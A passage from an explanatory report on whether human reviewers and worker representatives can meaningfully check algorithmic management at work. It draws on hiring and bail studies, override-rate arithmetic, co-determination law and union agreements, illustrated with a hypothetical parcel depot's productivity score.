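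These professionals were sceptical of the models, but their scepticism did not filter out bad advice. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. They tended to follow the discriminatory model when its recommendations matched their own preferences, and to overrule the fair one in favour of the applicants they preferred.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with them. Participants saw their role as representing their employer, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the software, and complained that they rarely found out whether a decision had been right. The depot's manager would have the same difficulty, because a worker who has been wrongly dismissed no longer has the chance to show they can do the job well.

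### Recruiters who improved a biased list

Reviewers did better in a field study at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for the company. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could examine the list before searching the database themselves, or skip the list.

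The study measured fairness as the chance that a woman's CV would be selected divided by the chance that a man's would, so a ratio below 1 means that women were less likely to be selected. The ratio was 0.70 for the software's top recommendations, 0.81 for candidates whom recruiters found without looking at the software's list, and 0.85 for candidates they contacted after looking at the list and then searching for more people.

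Recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the industry or how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may partly reflect the kinds of job involved. But job type cannot explain why recruiters did better than the software on the same vacancies. Where recruiters examined the list, its top recommendations scored 0.71, while the people they chose to contact from it scored 0.79. The recruiters had removed some of the imbalance, though women were still less likely to be selected.

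The system hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters may have improved the balance simply by judging the CVs differently from the software. Kaya and Bogers found that fairness rose with the attention candidates received. It was lowest among those recruiters only saw in a list and highest among those they contacted. The researchers also suspect that results varied from month to month because the company told recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy during busy periods.

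These recruiters had more freedom than the depot's manager. They saw an average of 106 CVs for each vacancy and could replace the software's suggestions with people they had found themselves, whereas the manager can only cross names off a list of ten. The study also did not follow candidates to the end of the hiring process, so it cannot show whether fairer lists led to fairer hiring.

Better software may also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe research by Dell'Acqua on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good.

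### When overruling the software makes things worse

A reviewer's disagreements with a system do not always improve its decisions. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or answering calls. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could consider the rating or ignore it.

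NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* reports that introducing the test increased the time new workers stayed in the job by about 15 per cent. This mattered to the companies because half their workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then examined cases where managers went against the test, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. Their data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. According to NBER, when the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between groups of hires, people stayed in the job for 5 per cent less time.

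The data did not show who had received job offers. Some managers may have hired yellow applicants only because the green ones had turned them down, which would look like overruling the test. The researchers therefore compared green applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month with the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. The green applicants stayed about 8 per cent longer. At the companies that recorded output, the researchers found no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for faster work.

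*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a later study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found a similar pattern in bail decisions in an American city, where judges could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some people evidently have the knowledge or judgement to correct a machine, but an employer would need to find out who they are.

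Most trials of language models as advisers have so far been in medicine, and *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and they did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it first or used it for a second opinion, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

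Such trials rest on the assumption that the advice is good. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased recommendations. The recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

This evidence does not show that the depot's manager should trust the score. The hiring test was designed to predict how workers would perform, and its developer had checked its questions against the records of earlier workers. The depot's score counts tasks regardless of how heavy they are, and it flags ten people even in a week when everyone works well. Overruling a score like that is much more likely to help than overruling the hiring test.

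### Why an override rate proves little

An employer that wants to show that its reviewers are independent might publish an override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that the reviewers reject. The manager in the depot example sees ten flags a week and reverses an average of 0.6 wrong ones and 0.35 sound ones, an override rate of 9.5 per cent. The next table compares this manager with three others who have the same rate. Each sees 520 flags a year, of which 156 are wrong.

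| Manager | Wrong flags reversed | Sound flags reversed | Wrong dismissals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses only wrong flags | 49 | 0 | 107 |
| The manager in the example | 31 | 18 | 125 |
| Reverses flags at random | 15 | 35 | 141 |
| Reverses only sound flags | 0 | 49 | 156 |

The last manager might be protecting friends who work badly. This manager would look as good on the override rate alone as the one who never reverses a correct flag.

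A low override rate can also mean either that the software makes few mistakes or that managers approve its decisions without opening the files. Courts may reasonably treat constant agreement with the software as a warning sign when they decide whether a person was meaningfully involved, but this agreement does not show whether the decisions were right.

A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. Suppose the depot introduced a less accurate score, so that six of its ten weekly flags were wrong, and the manager reversed two of those six. The override rate would rise to 20 per cent, but wrong dismissals would also rise, from 2.4 to 4 a week.

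To find out whether review works, the depot would have to know which flags were wrong, including those the manager upheld. This is difficult because the best evidence would be the worker's later performance, which the depot can't observe after a dismissal. Hoffman and colleagues could check some of the managers' decisions only because a few rejected applicants were hired later.

The depot could instead ask someone else to investigate one upheld flag a week, chosen at random, before the dismissal took effect. In the example, about 14 of the 52 flags checked in a year would be wrong. The checks would take a few hours a week and would reveal a serious problem that the override rate did not show.

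### Who benefits from a weak review

Ben Green argues that requiring a human reviewer can do harm even if the reviewer occasionally helps. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Since the evidence suggests that people often cannot, he argues that these policies give a false sense of security and make it easier for public bodies to adopt flawed systems. Officials can answer objections by promising a human check when they should fix or reject the system.

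Green was writing about governments, but the argument applies to employers too. The depot's directors might have approved a score that ignored the weight of parcels only because a manager would check the results before anyone was dismissed. In that case, review prevents 31 wrong dismissals a year, but it also helped get the system that causes the other 125 approved.

If the depot is going to use the score anyway, a weak check is still better than none, since removing the manager would raise wrong dismissals from 125 to 156. Green objects to treating the check as a reason to use the score. He would require an organisation to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works.

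People sometimes correct algorithms, as Jobindex's recruiters did on thousands of vacancies. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites British child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice, although it concludes that oversight fails in many other uses. These cases are evidence against assuming that review will fail, but they do not show whether it works for an employer that has never tested its own reviewers.

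In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone at the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The blame falls on the nearest human operator, and the system and its designers escape much of it.

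One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but points out that others had designed the control room and that the plant's management had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

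The depot's manager could end up in a similar position. If a tribunal found Ben's dismissal unfair, head office could say that the manager had signed it. Yet the manager did not design the score, could not change it and perhaps had six minutes to consider the case. In the OECD survey, 28 per cent of managers who used these tools reported unclear accountability when a decision was wrong, the most frequently reported concern.

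Holding the manager responsible might encourage more careful checking, but only if they have the means to check. An employer could appoint a competent overseer, as the AI Act will require for high-risk systems, and still not give that person the fact that would clear Ben.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

General training has had limited success as a remedy, and Green concluded that it solves only part of the problem. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious stereotypes and is often used in workplace bias training, before choosing candidates. These participants were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose people who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. The individual comparisons were not statistically significant, so the result is promising but not strong evidence.

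Practice may not help either. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

More specific information might be more useful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that scores recorded job interviews. Poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A reviewer who knew this could listen to the recording whenever the sound was bad. The depot could also tell managers that its score doesn't account for weight, but it would do better to correct the score.

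Asking people to decide before they see the software's advice has worked better. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, and Green also found that it can help. It would be awkward to arrange at the depot, because the manager knows that everyone on the list has a low score. The depot could mix the ten flagged workers with ten others and ask the manager to assess all 20 without seeing any scores. At an hour each, this would take 20 hours instead of ten, but it would show whether the manager could tell the two groups apart.

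Explanations have mixed results. They did not prevent discrimination in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can even increase over-reliance. They work better when they make the advice easy to check. Telling the manager that Ben's score is low "because of speed" only restates the claim that he is slow. A list showing that 80 per cent of his tasks were heavy would let the manager compare his workload with other workers' records.

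Employers could also require written reasons for decisions. In the 2022 version of his paper, Green said this still needed evaluation. If the depot's manager had to write a page to keep a worker but could dismiss one with a click, the rule would discourage the manager from correcting mistakes. Requiring the same explanation for both decisions would avoid this, though a busy manager could still paste "low score" into every form.

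Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring AI-assisted decisions for bias, and the idea of reviewing overrides to detect it came up in their workshops. Their experiment tested neither measure. An audit that only counted overrides could do harm if managers treated the number as a target. For example, a manager expected to reject 10 per cent of flags could meet that target by choosing them at random.

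Nearly 90 per cent of managers in the OECD survey said their firm had at least one measure to govern algorithmic management tools, such as guidelines, audits or consultation with workers. The OECD says more research is needed on how well such measures work.

Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes testing whether human oversight prevents harm, and not relying on it if it doesn't. Before dismissing anyone, the depot could give its managers 40 old cases that had already been investigated thoroughly, some of them wrongly flagged, and see how many of the wrong flags they caught in the time they would normally have. If they caught only one in five, the depot would have to change the review or stop using the score for dismissals.

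## Who can decide whether and how a system is used?

The manager who reviews the weekly list usually has no power to change the depot's score or stop its use for dismissals, which are decisions about the whole system. In practice, being in command of a system means being able to refuse it, set its purpose and targets, change it and switch it off. The employer normally holds all these powers, so it can meet some definitions of human-in-command while its workers have no say.

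Workers can gain a share of the power to decide in several ways. These differ mainly in what happens when workers and their employer disagree, for example when the workers' representatives object to the depot's score.

| Means | What representatives get | What the employer can do if they object |
|---|---|---|
| Information | An account of how the software works | Use the score anyway |
| Consultation | A chance to give an opinion and get a reply | Use the score anyway, once it has replied |
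| Co-determination | An equal say in the decision | Wait until the two sides agree or a neutral board decides |
| Collective agreement | Whatever rules the two sides have signed | Only what the agreement allows |

Workers can lose control of their work even if nobody intends it. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2025) examines a system whose managers were not trying to set up a surveillance regime. Knowledge about the work still became more centralised, and the workers lost power.

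### Information and consultation

Directive 2002/14/EC, which sets the EU's general rules, requires employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. Each country applies it either to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. The representatives can meet management, give an opinion and get a reply with reasons. Both sides should aim for an agreement, but the employer can go ahead without one.

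This Directive doesn't mention algorithms, so the depot could argue that a new scoring formula didn't change the organisation of work. The European Union's Platform Work Directive removes that argument for platforms. Its Article 13 extends consultation to decisions likely to introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems, or to change their use substantially. Representatives can bring in an expert if they need one to form an opinion, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate. The platform must also give representatives a detailed description of each system before using it.

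A platform the size of the depot, with 200 workers, would not have to pay for the expert. If workers have no representatives, the platform only has to inform them in writing. Representatives of self-employed couriers can get information about the systems, but Article 13 does not give them a right to be consulted. Couriers who rarely meet may struggle to choose representatives, so Article 20 requires platforms to give them a way to contact each other privately.

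The word "substantial" could cause disputes. If a supplier adjusted the depot's formula slightly every month, each update might be too small to require consultation, even if the formula looked completely different after a year.

Since 2021, ordinary employers in Spain, as well as platforms, have had to tell works councils about the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm that affects decisions on working conditions or on who gets and keeps a job. The rule came from negotiations between the government, unions and employers' organisations, and Social Europe called it a win for three-way bargaining. Ben's representatives could use the rule to find out that the score ignores the weight of parcels, but not to make the depot change the score.

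The food-delivery company Just Eat included a similar right in a collective agreement with the Spanish unions CCOO and UGT in December 2021. mind's *Just Eat online food platform negotiates agreement that regulates delivery driver work* reports that employees can learn the content of the algorithms that distribute work. When the parties signed a second agreement in January 2025, CCOO (2025) highlighted a pay review, a development plan for couriers and longer contracted hours. Unions have to weigh algorithms against subjects like these, and a union might reasonably give up a clause on software to get more hours for its members.

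### Co-determination in Germany

German works councils, which employees elect from among themselves, have a stronger right. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the works council's agreement before introducing or using technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts read "designed to" broadly, to include any technology that can do this, whatever the employer intends. The depot's scanners and weekly score would be covered whether or not they used AI.

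If the two sides cannot agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has an equal number of members from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision binds both sides. Austria and the Netherlands also require employers to get the works council's approval for monitoring technology.

A works council at the depot could accept the scanners on condition that the score accounted for weight. But this right covers only the monitoring technology, not the business as a whole. The employer would still decide whom to dismiss, though it must hear the council's view before each dismissal.

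Negotiating about software takes expertise. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, says workers' representatives need technical support and cites Germany's Works Council Modernisation Act of 2021 as a good example. Under that law, a works council that has to assess AI no longer needs to prove that it requires an expert. The OECD reports that German workers' representatives welcome the law but find it insufficient, partly because it helps only where a works council exists.

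Some app-based workers cannot elect a works council of their own. National Law Review's *German Federal Labor Court* (2026) describes three rulings from January 2026 about a food-delivery company that had managers and offices in some cities but only couriers in others. Couriers in several of the cities without managers had elected works councils. The court upheld decisions voiding the elections, because a delivery zone with its own shift schedule was not independent enough to count as an establishment.

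The ruling makes some sense, because a works council needs to negotiate with someone who can make decisions. But under it, a company that replaces local managers with an app may end up with fewer works councils.

### Agreements at Royal Mail and a German telecoms company

Royal Mail, the British postal company, and the Communication Workers Union (CWU) have negotiated for more than a decade about data from postal workers' handheld devices. CWU (2018) traces the talks to a 2013 agreement and a 2014 trial. The talks led to a 2018 national agreement on PDA Outdoor Actuals, a system that shows where a worker went so that a manager can go over the route with them afterwards.

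The main terms come from several documents:

- The data are "not about catching people out", or about using the technology "in an inappropriate way" in cases about someone's conduct or capability, according to the joint statement in CWU (2017).
- Managers had to brief all employees, with the local union representative's support, before the software went live in their unit.
- Royal Mail and the union would work out together what the end-of-shift reports contained.
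- The two sides would meet every month to review how managers were using the data, and union branches would report any breaches, as CWU (2019) explains.

The phrase "in an inappropriate way" weakens the joint statement, because a manager could claim that a particular disciplinary use was appropriate. The terms for Royal Mail's lorries are stricter (CWU, 2020). Data on a driver's performance stay confidential to that driver and may not appear on notice boards or in league tables. Managers may not use the new measures for discipline or day-to-day performance management, or to strengthen a disciplinary case.

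An agreement like the one for lorries would rule out the depot's weekly list, because the list could lead to dismissals based on tracking data. The depot could still use the data for other purposes. When a related part of Royal Mail adopted technology that monitors driving, the company hoped to save about 10 per cent on fuel by helping drivers to correct themselves. CWU (2021) says the agreement on that technology also kept the data out of individual performance and conduct cases.

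Managers may not respect such limits. In 2023, a House of Commons committee questioned Royal Mail's chief executive, Simon Thompson, about the use of technology to track and discipline postal workers. The committee displayed what appeared to be printed route maps from Outdoor Actuals, with yellow dots where a worker had stood still. The maps alone do not prove that managers broke the agreement, which allowed them to discuss routes with workers. But a manager could bring the same map to a disciplinary meeting, so the agreement depends on the union noticing misuse of the data.

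The German agreement deals with an earlier stage, when management is choosing what to buy. *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* (2023) describes a study by Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady of call centres at two similar telecoms companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. At the German company, management agreed with the works council to:

- consult it before purchasing new technologies
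- set out the digitalisation measures planned for the next two years
- use AI to improve the working environment while protecting workers' privacy

The first two commitments give the works council time to suggest a different product, or no product at all. The promise to improve the working environment would be harder to enforce, because the two sides could disagree about what counts as an improvement. Haipeter et al. (2024) describe similar arrangements at Deutsche Telekom, where management and the group works council have made a series of agreements on digital technology since 2016. These include a manifesto, a digital roadmap and a new "agile" form of agreement for IT.

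The Norwegian union objected to AI software that increased surveillance and to video monitoring that recorded workers' screens, but could not reach a compromise with management. It complained to the data protection authority, which found the monitoring system unlawful, and management returned to negotiations. Doellgast calls data protection law a useful but less efficient backup when bargaining fails.

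### The OECD's consultation experiment

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) tested whether consultation could produce a system that suited both employers and workers. Workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system. Changes to the simulation affected both productivity and the quality of their jobs.

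Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed how the technology should work and agreed on a design that they believed would preserve the firm's productivity gains and improve workers' jobs.

The result is encouraging, but it reflects participants' opinions of a simulation, so it doesn't show whether the gains would last through a busy period in a real workplace. Milanez calls for further research with more participants and in other sectors and countries. The German setting may matter a good deal, since managers who usually need a works council's consent have a strong reason to compromise. Managers who could ignore the workers' advice might have behaved differently.

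### How often employers consult

Almost two-thirds of firms consult workers or their representatives about algorithmic management, according to managers surveyed by the OECD. Workers might describe these consultations differently. In *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, responds to the same survey by calling the adoption rates for monitoring and evaluation tools alarming and the protections for workers inadequate.

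Consultation can also come too late. In the British call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied, managers often consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt AI, and the representatives had little say over its use in pay or discipline. A firm could still report this as consultation in a survey.

The European social partners' 2020 agreement on digitalisation was supposed to encourage earlier and better talks. It is not an EU law, so national employers' organisations and unions had to implement it themselves within three years. In Spain, they included proposals on the subject in a national agreement, which the Directorate General of Labour (2023) registered and published.

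The proposals have had limited effect on collective agreements. *The impact of algorithmic human resource management*, a Spanish study, found that these agreements still contained too few specific clauses on algorithmic management, despite the national and European texts. Spain already had a legal right to information on algorithms, so one might have expected its unions to do better than most. But a study of one country is weak evidence about the rest of Europe.

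Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining* describes a database of bargaining clauses from Public Services International, a federation of public service unions. The database, which advises union negotiators, recommends that the "human in control principle" become the norm. Each workplace still needs a negotiated clause that states what the human controls.

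### Why a right to control a system may be hard to use

Many employers buy their software, and the supplier may have built in choices that employers and workers used to negotiate. Social Europe warns that targets, schedules and disciplinary rules can then look like technical necessities. The managers who negotiate with workers may not understand these choices either. Pannini and Benassi report that many call-centre managers had only a limited understanding of the scoring algorithms. Developers and managers assured workers that the software analysed only the technical content of calls, but union representatives suspected that it might also penalise certain accents.

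An employer can deal with some of this before signing the contract. The depot could require its supplier to disclose the scoring formula and let the depot change it. If it waits until after the purchase, the supplier could charge for every change.

The local manager may not be able to change the settings even when the employer can. If head office applies the same score at 30 depots, representatives can't get it changed by negotiating with one depot's manager, however sympathetic that manager is. They need to negotiate at the level that controls the settings. German law allows for this through a central works council, which handles matters affecting several workplaces.

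An agreement can also outlast the system it was written for. In March 2021, Parcelforce, Royal Mail's parcel business, agreed with the CWU on the use of a route analysis system. Parcelforce later lost access to the system because it integrated its technology with Royal Mail's, according to the CWU's *Agreed National Guidelines for the Deployment of PDA Outdoor Actuals in Parcelforce* (2026). The two sides had to negotiate again over the replacement, although it was built on the same platform and gave similar information. An agreement covering any system that records workers' routes would have been less likely to need replacing than one covering a named product.

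Switching a system off may be too expensive to be a realistic threat. If the depot turned off its software, it would first have to hire and train a dozen or more dispatchers to make the daily assignments by hand.

Turning off only the weekly score would cause very little disruption, because parcels would keep moving without it. Representatives should find out early whether an employer can switch off each function separately. If scoring and task allocation can only be switched off together, the right to switch off the score may be worthless in practice.

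### Bargaining rights against managerial freedom

Unions and many labour lawyers argue that consultation is too weak for these decisions. Social Europe says that asking workers to comment shortly before employers install a system gives them no meaningful influence. It calls for the planned Quality Jobs Act to promote collective bargaining over how employers introduce, design and substantially change these systems. *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain* (Collins and Atkinson, 2023) describes a similar call from labour lawyers to make "negotiating the algorithm" a central aim of talks between employers and unions.

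The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) recommends stronger information and consultation rights, annual impact assessments and a complete ban on automated termination. The combination is sensible because a ban would also protect workers who have a weak union or none.

Workers also tend to know things that software buyers don't. Anyone who works near Ben could tell head office that the heavy parcels arrive at his bay. The World Economic Forum's *Business–labour cooperation and long-term competitiveness in the age of AI* (2026) makes a business case for consulting workers and cites research that links their participation to productivity and innovation.

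Employers worry about losing speed and flexibility. Mondaq's *Voluntary Employee Representative Bodies In Germany* reports that many companies regard the works council law as outdated and too restrictive. Some prefer voluntary staff forums, which can have rights to information and consultation without co-determination. Claudia De Meulemeester, a corporate governance specialist, told BBC Mundo in Prensa Libre's *Mitbestimmung* that unions tend to resist changes that greatly affect staff, and that having to make concessions can delay companies. She was talking mainly about worker representatives on company boards, but a works council can also delay software by withholding consent.

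In Germany, 56 per cent of companies introducing new processes reported conflicts over the resulting reorganisation (Stettes, 2024, *Digitale und ökologische Transformation, betriebliche Konfliktfelder und die Rolle von Betriebsräten*). Works councils did not necessarily cause these conflicts, since workers without one may be just as unhappy. In the OECD's survey, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, for not adopting algorithmic management in France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain. Japan has no German-style works councils, so employers may face resistance even without them.

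The best evidence on what co-determination costs companies comes from a study of German factories that introduced robots, described in Reporter.gr's *ifo*. Factories with works councils were about 10 per cent more productive than others before the robots were introduced, a difference that was not statistically significant, and almost 30 per cent more productive afterwards. Better-run factories may be more likely to have works councils, and findings about robots may not apply to scheduling software. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that co-determination usually prevents companies from benefiting from new technology.

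Small firms have a stronger objection. A shop with eight employees may have no representatives, and a formal procedure for choosing rota software would take longer than asking everyone directly. The thresholds in Directive 2002/14/EC already exempt such firms. An American proposal in Commonplace's *Breaking AI's Black Box* sets a much higher threshold of 500 employees. Larger employers would have to consult workers before deploying AI that affected their wages, hours or conditions, and consider their concerns in a written decision. The depot would be exempt unless everyone in its parent company were counted.

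Employers are also right that nobody should have to negotiate every software update. They could avoid this by agreeing on what the system is for, what data it uses and what can happen to workers because of it. The depot could then fix bugs without negotiating, but would need a new agreement before using productivity scores for dismissals. A decision that affects 520 flagged cases a year seems unlikely to be too urgent to discuss first.

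Legal rights alone may not be enough to bring about such agreements. Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) found in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* that talks worked better where employers could not easily avoid them, where institutions supported workers' collective voice, and where unions included different groups of workers.

### Joint control of the depot's score

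Suppose the depot's workers had a works council that could negotiate the scoring rule with head office. It might first propose a score that adjusted for heavy parcels. This would take Ben off the list, but someone else would replace him, because the software would still flag the lowest 5 per cent.

The works council would therefore also need to negotiate the cut-off. It could ask the depot to flag only people who fell below an agreed standard for several weeks. The table assumes that this would cut the list from ten workers a week to five, and wrong flags from three to one, and that the manager would still catch 20 per cent of wrong flags.

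| | Wrong flags a year | Caught by the manager | Wrong dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager reviews the existing list | 156 | 31 | 125 |
| Jointly agreed rule, then the same review | 52 | 10 | 42 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why changing the rule can achieve more than improving the review. To reach 42 wrong dismissals under the old rule, the manager would have to catch 73 per cent of wrong flags instead of 20 per cent. The new rule would also give the manager two hours for each case, so the review might improve as well.

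A better rule would help workers who are never flagged. Under the old score, a worker with heavy parcels has to hurry or skip breaks to stay out of the lowest 5 per cent. A manager who reviews only flagged cases cannot relieve that pressure and may never find out about it.

Representatives can also make agreements that treat some workers unfairly. In the study of factories with robots, works councils protected production workers' earnings partly at the expense of other employees. At the depot, the 180 workers on the day shift might accept a standard that is unfair to the 20 on the night shift, who have fewer colleagues to help with heavy loads. The works council could guard against this by comparing how often the new rule flags workers on each shift and by including a night worker in the negotiations.
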